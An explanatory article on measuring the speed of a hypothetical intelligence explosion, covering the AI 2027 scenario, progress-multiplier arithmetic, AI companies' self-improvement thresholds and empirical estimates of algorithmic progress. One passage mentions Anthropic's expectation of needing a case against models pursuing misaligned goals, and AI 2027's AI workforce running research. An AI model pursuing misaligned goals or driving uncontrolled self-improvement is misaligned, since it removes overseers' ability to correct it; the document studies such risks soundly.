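# Measuring the speed of an intelligence explosion in years of algorithmic progress per week

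## What a year of algorithmic progress per week means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes much faster as a result. Forecasters commonly measure the speed by how long it takes to match the improvement in AI methods that an ordinary past year brought. If it takes seven days, the speed is a year of algorithmic progress per week.

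A well-known depiction of a year of algorithmic progress per week comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI models do more and more of its research. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Inside this workforce, "a year passes every week". AI 2027 also describes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress as about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, and rounds this to a year's worth every week (52 would be exact). The researchers' thinking speed and the pace of algorithmic progress are separate measures, and they need not increase by the same factor. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it plausible that the events of 2027 could unfold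 up to five times slower or faster.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes explicit what Good left implicit, that each better system can build a better one in turn. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and the paper uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work. Good's definition doesn't specify a speed, so it fits a loop that takes ten years as well as one that takes ten days.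 A unit such as years of algorithmic progress per week measures that speed.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that AI systems improve when developers use more computing power or find better software. Computing power, or "compute", is usually measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AI 2027 gives 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many. Developers get more compute by buying more chips or waiting for better ones. Software covers nearly everything else, including the model's design, the training procedure, the data, and the tools that surround the finished system.

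Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that lets a model reach a given performance with less compute. Many writers call this "software progress". The researcher Anson Ho prefers that name in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post of personal views, because much of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

Suppose a model reaches a certain test score after 10²⁵ training operations. A year later, with better methods, another model reaches the same score with a third as many, so training efficiency has tripled. Researchers combine this gain with growth in hardware by defining effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A company that triples both its efficiency and its training compute has nine times the effective compute. Its new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods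 on nine times as many operations.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, turn this into an equation. They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from the number of its adjustable parameters, N, and the amount of text in its training data, D. They then let both quantities grow with the calendar even when the real N and D stay the same:

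- effective N = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀))
- effective D = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the current year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each word of data more effective. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow at the rate a + b. If better methods doubled effective N every 16 months and effective D every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

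The concept fits some cases poorly. Anson Ho's post gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. On paper, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but someone must already have trained the larger model, and distillation does not lead to a better one. The simple multiplication also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one, which Ho doubts.

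Some improvements hardly register as saved compute. Forethought mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and adding a simple interface. That step mattered a great deal to users, but it is hard to say how many months of efficiency gains it was worth. Developers can turn efficiency into capability by using the compute they save to train a larger model, but there is no agreed way to convert a year of algorithmic progress, which is a quantity of saved compute, into a quantity of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about recent mathematical models of the subject, many of which describe an explosion in efficiency or in the supply of AI labour. The paper treats such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

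### From a multiplier to years per week

"A year of progress" has to be defined by a baseline rate, which depends on the years chosen and how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language modelling performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. In an Epoch AI post of early 2026, Anson Ho's personal best guess was nearer tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The examples below use threefold for convenience.

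The progress multiplier, m, is the current pace of algorithmic progress divided by the baseline rate. A year has 52 weeks, so a multiplier of m gives m/52 years of progress per week. The last column of the table shows how much progress each pace would produce if it held for 13 weeks, a quarter of a year.

| Progress multiplier | Years of progress per week | Time to make one year of progress | Efficiency gain after 13 weeks, if a normal year brings 3× |
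|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 26 weeks | 1.7× |
| 5 | 0.10 | about 10 weeks | 3.9× |
| 10 | 0.19 | about 5 weeks | 16× |
| 25 | 0.48 | about 15 days | 960× |
| 52 | 1 | 1 week | 1.6 million× |
| 250 | 4.8 | about 35 hours | 7 × 10²⁹× |

The top row, a multiplier of 2, is close to something that has already happened. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two. The match is loose because benchmark scores reflect added compute as well as better algorithms. The rows for 5, 25 and 250 are forecasts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) attaches those multipliers to successive milestones on the way to superintelligence.

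The last column grows so quickly because efficiency gains multiply. At a year per week, 13 weeks contain 13 years of progress, and 13 threefold gains in a row come to 3¹³, or 1,594,323. The compute needed for a given performance would halve every four or five days. A training run that took GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the start of the quarter would take about 10¹⁹ at the end. The total also depends heavily on how much efficiency improves in a normal year. The same 13 weeks yield a factor of about 8,000 if the yearly gain is twofold, and ten trillion if it is tenfold. Two forecasters who both predict "a year per week" may therefore expect very different amounts of progress in a quarter.

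The multiplier does not show whether methods could improve by anything like a millionfold. AI 2027 is explicit that its multiplier is a relative speed. It gives an example in which the compute cost of training a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year, and automation then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, "but not for long". Perhaps it halves five to ten times in all before researchers run into diminishing returns and then hard limits. Human researchers would have reached the same limits after five to ten years, while the AI systems reach them within weeks. At a multiplier of 52, those halvings would take five to ten weeks and reduce the cost by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. By this reasoning, AI research might reach the speeds in the bottom rows of the table, but only briefly. The entry of 7 × 10²⁹ is best read as a sign that no such pace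 could last a quarter.

Speed multipliers can also mislead readers who don't know what the current pace is being compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a counterfactual: how many weeks a leading AI project would need, without any AI model newer than 2024, to match one week of algorithmic progress made with newer models. Neither version of the project may add much compute. Other measurements compare today's pace with the historical record. The two methods agree only if unaided researchers would still progress at their old rate. Suppose research has become harder, and unaided researchers would now need two years to make what used to be one year of progress. A counterfactual multiplier of 52 would then mean half a historical year of progress per week. The counterfactual is the better measure of what AI contributes to research. The historical comparison is more useful for judging how quickly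 capabilities are changing, and it is more practical because nobody has to guess how a company would have fared without its own tools.

### Faster researchers, faster algorithms, faster AI

A researcher who thinks 50 times faster makes discoveries less than 50 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and the number of chips has not changed. AI 2027 accounts for this in its scenario. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI. This multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments.

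Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly estimate the loss in a simpler case, where digital copies that work 30 times faster replace every researcher at a company but the chips stay the same. Each copy then has a thirtieth of the compute that its human original had per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted and extrapolated from informal polls of researchers to guess that this would cut the pace of progress to 22% of what 30-fold speed would otherwise give, or about 7 times the human pace. The copies would experience a year every 12 days, but the company would take 52 days to make a year of algorithmic progress. The polls are weak evidence for the exact figure, as Kokotajlo and Lifland admit, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. In the September 2027 passage, fiftyfold speed alone would therefore not have produced fiftyfold progress. The two figures match because Agent-4's superior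 skill and the number of copies make up for the shortage of compute.

Speeding up algorithmic progress speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growing compute. Automated research speeds up algorithmic progress at once, but chip production and data centre construction continue at their usual pace, at least for a while. In the scenario's June 2027, a multiplier of 10 gives a year of algorithmic progress roughly every month, but overall progress is only about five times faster.

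Suppose that in a normal year, algorithms and compute each triple effective compute, for a total of two threefold gains. If algorithmic progress runs at 52 times its normal rate while compute grows as usual, a year brings 52 threefold gains from algorithms and one from compute. Those 53 gains equal 26.5 normal years of progress, so a company that makes a year of algorithmic progress per week makes about half a year of total progress per week. In general, if algorithmic progress runs at m times its normal rate, total progress runs at (m + 1)/2 times its normal rate. Halving m gives a good approximation when m is large, but not when it is small. At m = 2, total progress runs at 1.5 times its normal rate, whereas halving would suggest no speed-up.

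The even split is a rough estimate. In a year with 52 years of software progress, total progress would be about 35 years if algorithms accounted for two thirds of normal progress, and about 17 years if they accounted for one third.

Anyone comparing published figures has to convert between overall AI progress and software progress, though the sources often don't mention this. *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, uses interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, and to estimate the resulting pace of AI progress. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged around 5. Because the question was about overall progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to get a multiplier for software progress.

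## Where companies and forecasters set the threshold

There is no agreed progress multiplier at which AI progress becomes an intelligence explosion, and the older definitions don't use a multiplier. Anthropic sets a threshold in its safety policy at twice the normal pace of overall AI progress, and OpenAI sets one at five times. Forecasters at Forethought use multipliers of 3 and 10. A year of algorithmic progress per week is a multiplier of 52. Some of these figures measure overall progress and others measure only algorithmic progress, so they need to be converted before they can be compared.

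### Bostrom and Christiano on fast take-offs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), classified take-offs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Converting these durations into speeds requires knowing how much algorithmic progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence. If it is one year of ordinary progress, a company progressing at a year per week gets there in seven days, which is a fast take-off. If it is ten years, the same company needs ten weeks, and if it is a hundred, nearly two years, both of which count as moderate.

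In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test based on the world economy. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling, and fast otherwise. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow take-off would be far faster than anything in economic history.

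Output also depends on factories, regulation and how readily businesses adopt new tools, which a progress multiplier doesn't measure. A company could run at a multiplier of 52 for ten weeks without any visible effect on that year's economic statistics. The test also depends on which of two events comes first, so nobody can apply it until at least one has happened, and a company that wants a warning needs something it can check sooner.

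### Anthropic's line at double the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for models that can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if it observed or projected the effective training compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

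Anthropic estimated average growth in that period at about 35-fold a year, which it built up from three yearly factors:

- 4.2 for growth in the compute that developers use to train leading models
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements that developers add after the main training run

These multiply to about 35. Growth compounds, so two such years bring 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. "Twice the pace" therefore means about 1,000-fold growth in a year rather than 70-fold.

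The figure of 1,000 is less certain than it looks. Anthropic took the first two factors from Epoch AI's research but called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. A factor of 2 would put the threshold at about 550-fold, and a factor of 5 at about 3,500-fold.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the 1,000-fold figure and set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, or that it doubles the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Doubling productivity is the easier standard to meet, because researchers would still have the same chips to run experiments on, so capabilities would improve less than twice as fast.

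In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant a doubling of the pace of progress in capabilities. Version 3.1 of its policy gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean roughly 81-fold growth in a year.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to cross the line. Anthropic's models might become able to replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might undergo "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that likely relate to automated research. For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" what it calls "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The pace counts as double when a single year brings the progress of two baseline years. Four conditions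 apply:

- The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- It is also double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, over at least three model generations, without such contributions.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

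In July, Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest observed pace, which makes the threshold harder to meet. If research has become harder, AI tools may double the pace that unaided researchers would manage and still leave progress no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because such a trend may well continue at the same rate. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been hard to define. The word "expect" has already mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models.

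The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed more than the threshold itself. In 2025, Anthropic required that crossing it be met with security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The company also expected to need a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old system as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training unless it could be certain of safety.

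Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. Another goal was to get better at breaking its own safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that goal as complete in October 2026.

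Anthropic still recommends that the whole industry protect against state-backed theft, but will not commit to doing so alone. It promises to delay development if it clearly leads every competitor, or if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

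### OpenAI's fivefold line and Google's unnumbered one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. OpenAI does not tie this level to a pace of progress. A High rating requires stronger security controls.

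The Critical level means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other would be AI causing "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

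*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one release with another, or said how many months "several" is. In OpenAI's own example, the length of a generation depends on whether it ends when the new model is announced or when it is released. The company released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. The generation took 14 weeks if it ended with the announcement, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks. If it ended with the release, it took 31 weeks, and a fifth is about six.

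The critique also objects that OpenAI alone judges whether it has crossed the threshold. The critique proposes halting when AI systems can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold would be easier to check, but it measures what a model can do rather than how quickly models are improving.

OpenAI's first Critical rating was for cybersecurity. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might reach that level, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one kind and paused much related research, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for release. A Critical rating for self-improvement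 might lead to a different response, since the danger would come from the research itself.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets no numerical threshold. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends progressively stronger protection of model weights at these levels. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release or high-risk internal use. Unlike OpenAI, it lets development continue in the meantime. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither level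 as reached.

Google's threshold has no number, which avoids false precision, but outsiders cannot tell when Google has crossed it. Two companies could adopt Google's wording even if one considered a 50% speed-up substantial and the other required a tripling.

### The thresholds on one scale

Forethought's thresholds measure the size of a software intelligence explosion by how many years of AI progress it compresses into less than one year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden think it is more likely than not to compress more than 3 years of progress, but unlikely to compress more than 10. They define a year of progress as the overall progress that compute and software together produce in a year at recent rates, but the explosion has to produce it through software alone.

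We can compare these thresholds as multiples of the normal rate of algorithmic progress if we assume that half of a normal year's progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, and that compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Overall progress at k times its normal rate then requires algorithmic progress at 2k − 1 times its normal rate, which is 3 for Anthropic's threshold (k = 2) and 9 for OpenAI's (k = 5). In Anthropic's 81-fold example, compute contributes its usual factor of 3 and algorithms contribute the other 27, or three threefold gains. Forethought's markers exclude growth in compute, so algorithms must account for all the progress, and the multipliers are 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 10 = 20.

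| Threshold | Pace as stated | Algorithmic progress multiplier | Years of algorithmic progress per week | Time to make one year of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 2 years of overall progress in one year | 3 | 0.06 | about 17 weeks |
| Forethought, lower marker | 3 years of overall progress in under a year, from software alone | 6 | 0.12 | about 9 weeks |
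| OpenAI, Critical | a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | 9 | 0.17 | about 6 weeks |
| Forethought, upper marker | 10 years of overall progress in under a year, from software alone | 20 | 0.38 | about 18 days |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | a year of algorithmic progress per week | 52 | 1 | 1 week |

The table omits Google's acceleration level and OpenAI's High level because neither specifies a pace. The other entries assume that algorithms account for half of normal progress. If they account for two thirds, Anthropic's threshold falls to 2.5 and OpenAI's to 7. If they account for one third, those thresholds rise to 4 and 13, and Forethought's upper marker rises to 30. No threshold comes near 52 under any of these splits.

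Forethought's markers also differ from the other rows because they measure an amount of progress. A company running at a year per week would pass the lower marker after six weeks and the upper one after 20, if its methods still had room to improve. In AI 2027's example of diminishing returns, progress ran into limits after only five to ten years' worth of algorithmic gains. In that case, a company could reach a year per week, perhaps pass Forethought's lower marker, and stop well short of the upper one.

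### Why companies draw the line so low

A company uses a threshold to decide when to begin work that takes months or years, whereas AI 2027 uses 52 times the normal rate to describe how fast algorithmic progress might eventually be. OpenAI says it has a High level because it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time it reaches Critical, so it must have made significant progress on them earlier. During a six-month security upgrade, 18 months' worth of algorithmic progress would occur at three times the normal rate, and 26 years' worth at 52 times, if that much progress is possible.

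If each advance speeds up the next, a low threshold may not give a company much warning either. Going from a multiplier of 3 to 52 takes about four doublings. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from 4 in March 2027 to about 50 in September, so a company in OpenBrain's position would have roughly half a year. Although this is only a scenario, it explains Anthropic's condition that the trend must seem likely to accelerate further, since a one-off doubling that then levelled off would be much less alarming.

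Measurement also takes time. Zinner points out that developers have already done the research behind a new model by the time its benchmark scores show a faster trend. A company that waits for proof will therefore act late, which is a reason to set the threshold low and to let forecasts count toward it.

A low threshold is ambiguous because a company can double its pace by hiring people and buying chips, so Anthropic has to determine whether automation was responsible. There would be little need to do this for a 52-fold speedup, which no amount of hiring could produce. The critique of OpenAI's framework calls its fivefold threshold too permissive and points to Anthropic's twofold threshold as stricter. Anthropic's number is lower, but OpenAI's threshold calls for a halt while Anthropic's calls for a list of plans, and a company can more easily set a low threshold when the consequences of crossing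 it are milder.

### How the baseline moves each line

Suppose that effective compute grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and that progress then ran 50% faster for several years only because companies spent more. Effective compute would then grow about 200-fold a year, so a company would already be making one and a half years of 2018–2024 progress each year. Anthropic's 2025 wording would keep the threshold at two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year, or 1,225-fold growth. The July 2026 wording would make the faster pace the baseline, and doubling that pace would take three years of 2018–2024 progress in one year, or about 43,000-fold growth.

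The baseline excludes periods of significant AI help, so someone has to decide when that help became significant. A later date can let more of the recent fast progress into the baseline, which raises the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August 2026 that its speed-up during 2025 came from factors other than AI, though it thought its models had helped to keep the faster trend going.

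OpenAI measures against 2024, so its threshold stays fixed as the industry speeds up. If normal progress doubled for reasons unrelated to AI, five times the 2024 rate would be only two and a half times the new normal rate. Forethought uses "recent rates", which depend on the date of the forecast, and Google uses "historical rates" without giving dates. AI 2027's counterfactual multiplier could rise only because unaided research became harder. Anthropic's July revision rules out crossing the threshold that way.

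## Measuring algorithmic progress from past models

In most of the examples so far, a year of algorithmic progress has meant a threefold gain in efficiency. Researchers who study past models have estimated gains from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The evidence is thin, and their methods measure different things.

### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

The most direct method starts with a fixed level of performance, such as a score of 50% on a benchmark. The researcher lists every model that has reached that level, with its release date and training compute, and keeps only those that needed less compute than all earlier ones. The researcher then plots the logarithm of their compute against time and fits a straight line. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, the compute needed shrinks tenfold each year. In general, if the compute needed shrinks F-fold each year, the line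 falls by log₁₀ F orders of magnitude a year, and the compute needed halves every 12 × log 2 / log F months.

Each line usually has only a handful of points, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models max out most benchmarks within a year or two. With so few points, a difference between companies can look like progress over time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain (5¹²) every year, but it's more likely that OpenAI was already the more efficient company.

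### A scaling law that improves with time

Another approach fits one equation to all the models at once, including those that set no record. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 using the effective parameters and effective data defined earlier, with their yearly growth rates a and b. Their preferred equation is:

- error = A / (effective N)^α + B / (effective D)^β

The constants A, B, α and β describe how error falls as models and datasets grow. A computer searches for the values of all six constants that best reproduce the errors of real models. With the fitted values of a and b, effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

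The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their errors in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the errors of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year (with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six, citing a 2024 study.

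The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Using updated data, Epoch AI puts the same study's range at 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The equation also assumes that every company has equally good methods on any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Compute and methods improved together over the period, so the fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

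Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues report no gain even half that large in their data. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since both reduce the compute needed.

### Retraining old designs

Experiments can test where such a gain might have come from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it 7.9-fold at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold they would have predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

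They found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at different scales. The transformer, a design introduced in 2017, largely replaced the older LSTM and is used in nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a company gets more out of the same invention each time it trains a larger model.

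Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. In the latest version of their paper, the gains at that scale are:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, known as Chinchilla scaling
- about 2.6-fold from innovations that help equally at every scale

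Together these amount to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Extrapolating that far would turn a small error in the measured slope into a large error in the result. The claim that gains depend on scale is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 2.1.

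If it is right, the historical rate is a poor guide to how fast research would go with a fixed stock of chips. Part of each past "year of algorithmic progress" arrived because companies bought more compute, and automated researchers would have to replace that part with new discoveries. The measured rate also depends on the reference design. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each word, improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but shows no progress compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

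In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Over the period, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Using both together raised it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. That is only a third of the product of the two gains, so the separate improvements again overlapped.

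The result supports Millidge's view, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that architecture and training methods have only recently begun to contribute more. It may also help explain a comparison Anson Ho makes between OpenAI's GPT-2 and V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that gain, but better data could explain some of the rest.

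Patel and Han don't treat 1.57 as the rate for leading companies. Their runs were too small to benefit from many innovations that matter at scale, and they left out synthetic data, which companies use heavily. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

### Sixtyfold a year for catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. Aaron Scher wrote it for MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each five-point step on the index, it fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with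 the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which means the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, or halves about every two months. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall per year.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and performed better. A tenfold reduction in compute over that period is equivalent to roughly 40-fold a year.

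The average depends heavily on one level, an index score of 45, where the compute needed fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. That gap does not reflect a tenfold efficiency gain invented that week. Without this level, Scher's weights would give about 25-fold instead of 57-fold.

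A critic in the comments thought the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic also agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. Scher's best guess, after considering other evidence, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

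The estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the cost of an existing capability falls after someone has achieved it. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best models could become with the same compute. Catching up is easier because developers know the goal is possible, may know how a competitor reached it, and can use the stronger model to produce training data for a smaller one. Catch-up progress determines how soon a dangerous capability spreads to developers with small budgets, but an intelligence explosion requires new capabilities, so frontier progress is the more relevant measure.

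Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how much such measures can differ within one dataset. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute on scores from improvements shared across the field and advantages specific to each developer. Shared progress between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, was 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The data end little more than two years after the first model reached that score, so these falls amount to at least 5-fold and 50-fold a year, respectively.

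Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency could be 41 times as efficient as its models at the 10th. A line through the most compute-efficient models follows the extremes of that spread, along with any model whose compute was underestimated. As more developers release more models, the extremes move further out even if typical methods stay the same.

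Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That share is probably too high, because the leading early model in their data is Meta's Llama 2 70B rather than the more capable GPT-4. Compute grows nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 in under two years, while the industry's largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year.

### Reading a rate from a capabilities index

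A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, which gives researchers a longer record than any single test can. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

- score = σ(s × (C − D))

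Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and s sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if they share no benchmarks. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

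This rise includes the effect of added compute. To remove it, Ho, Denain and colleagues use a second equation, C = k × ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of a developer's methods. They estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes made with the same recipe, and get an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting that improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so they estimate sixfold algorithmic progress a year.

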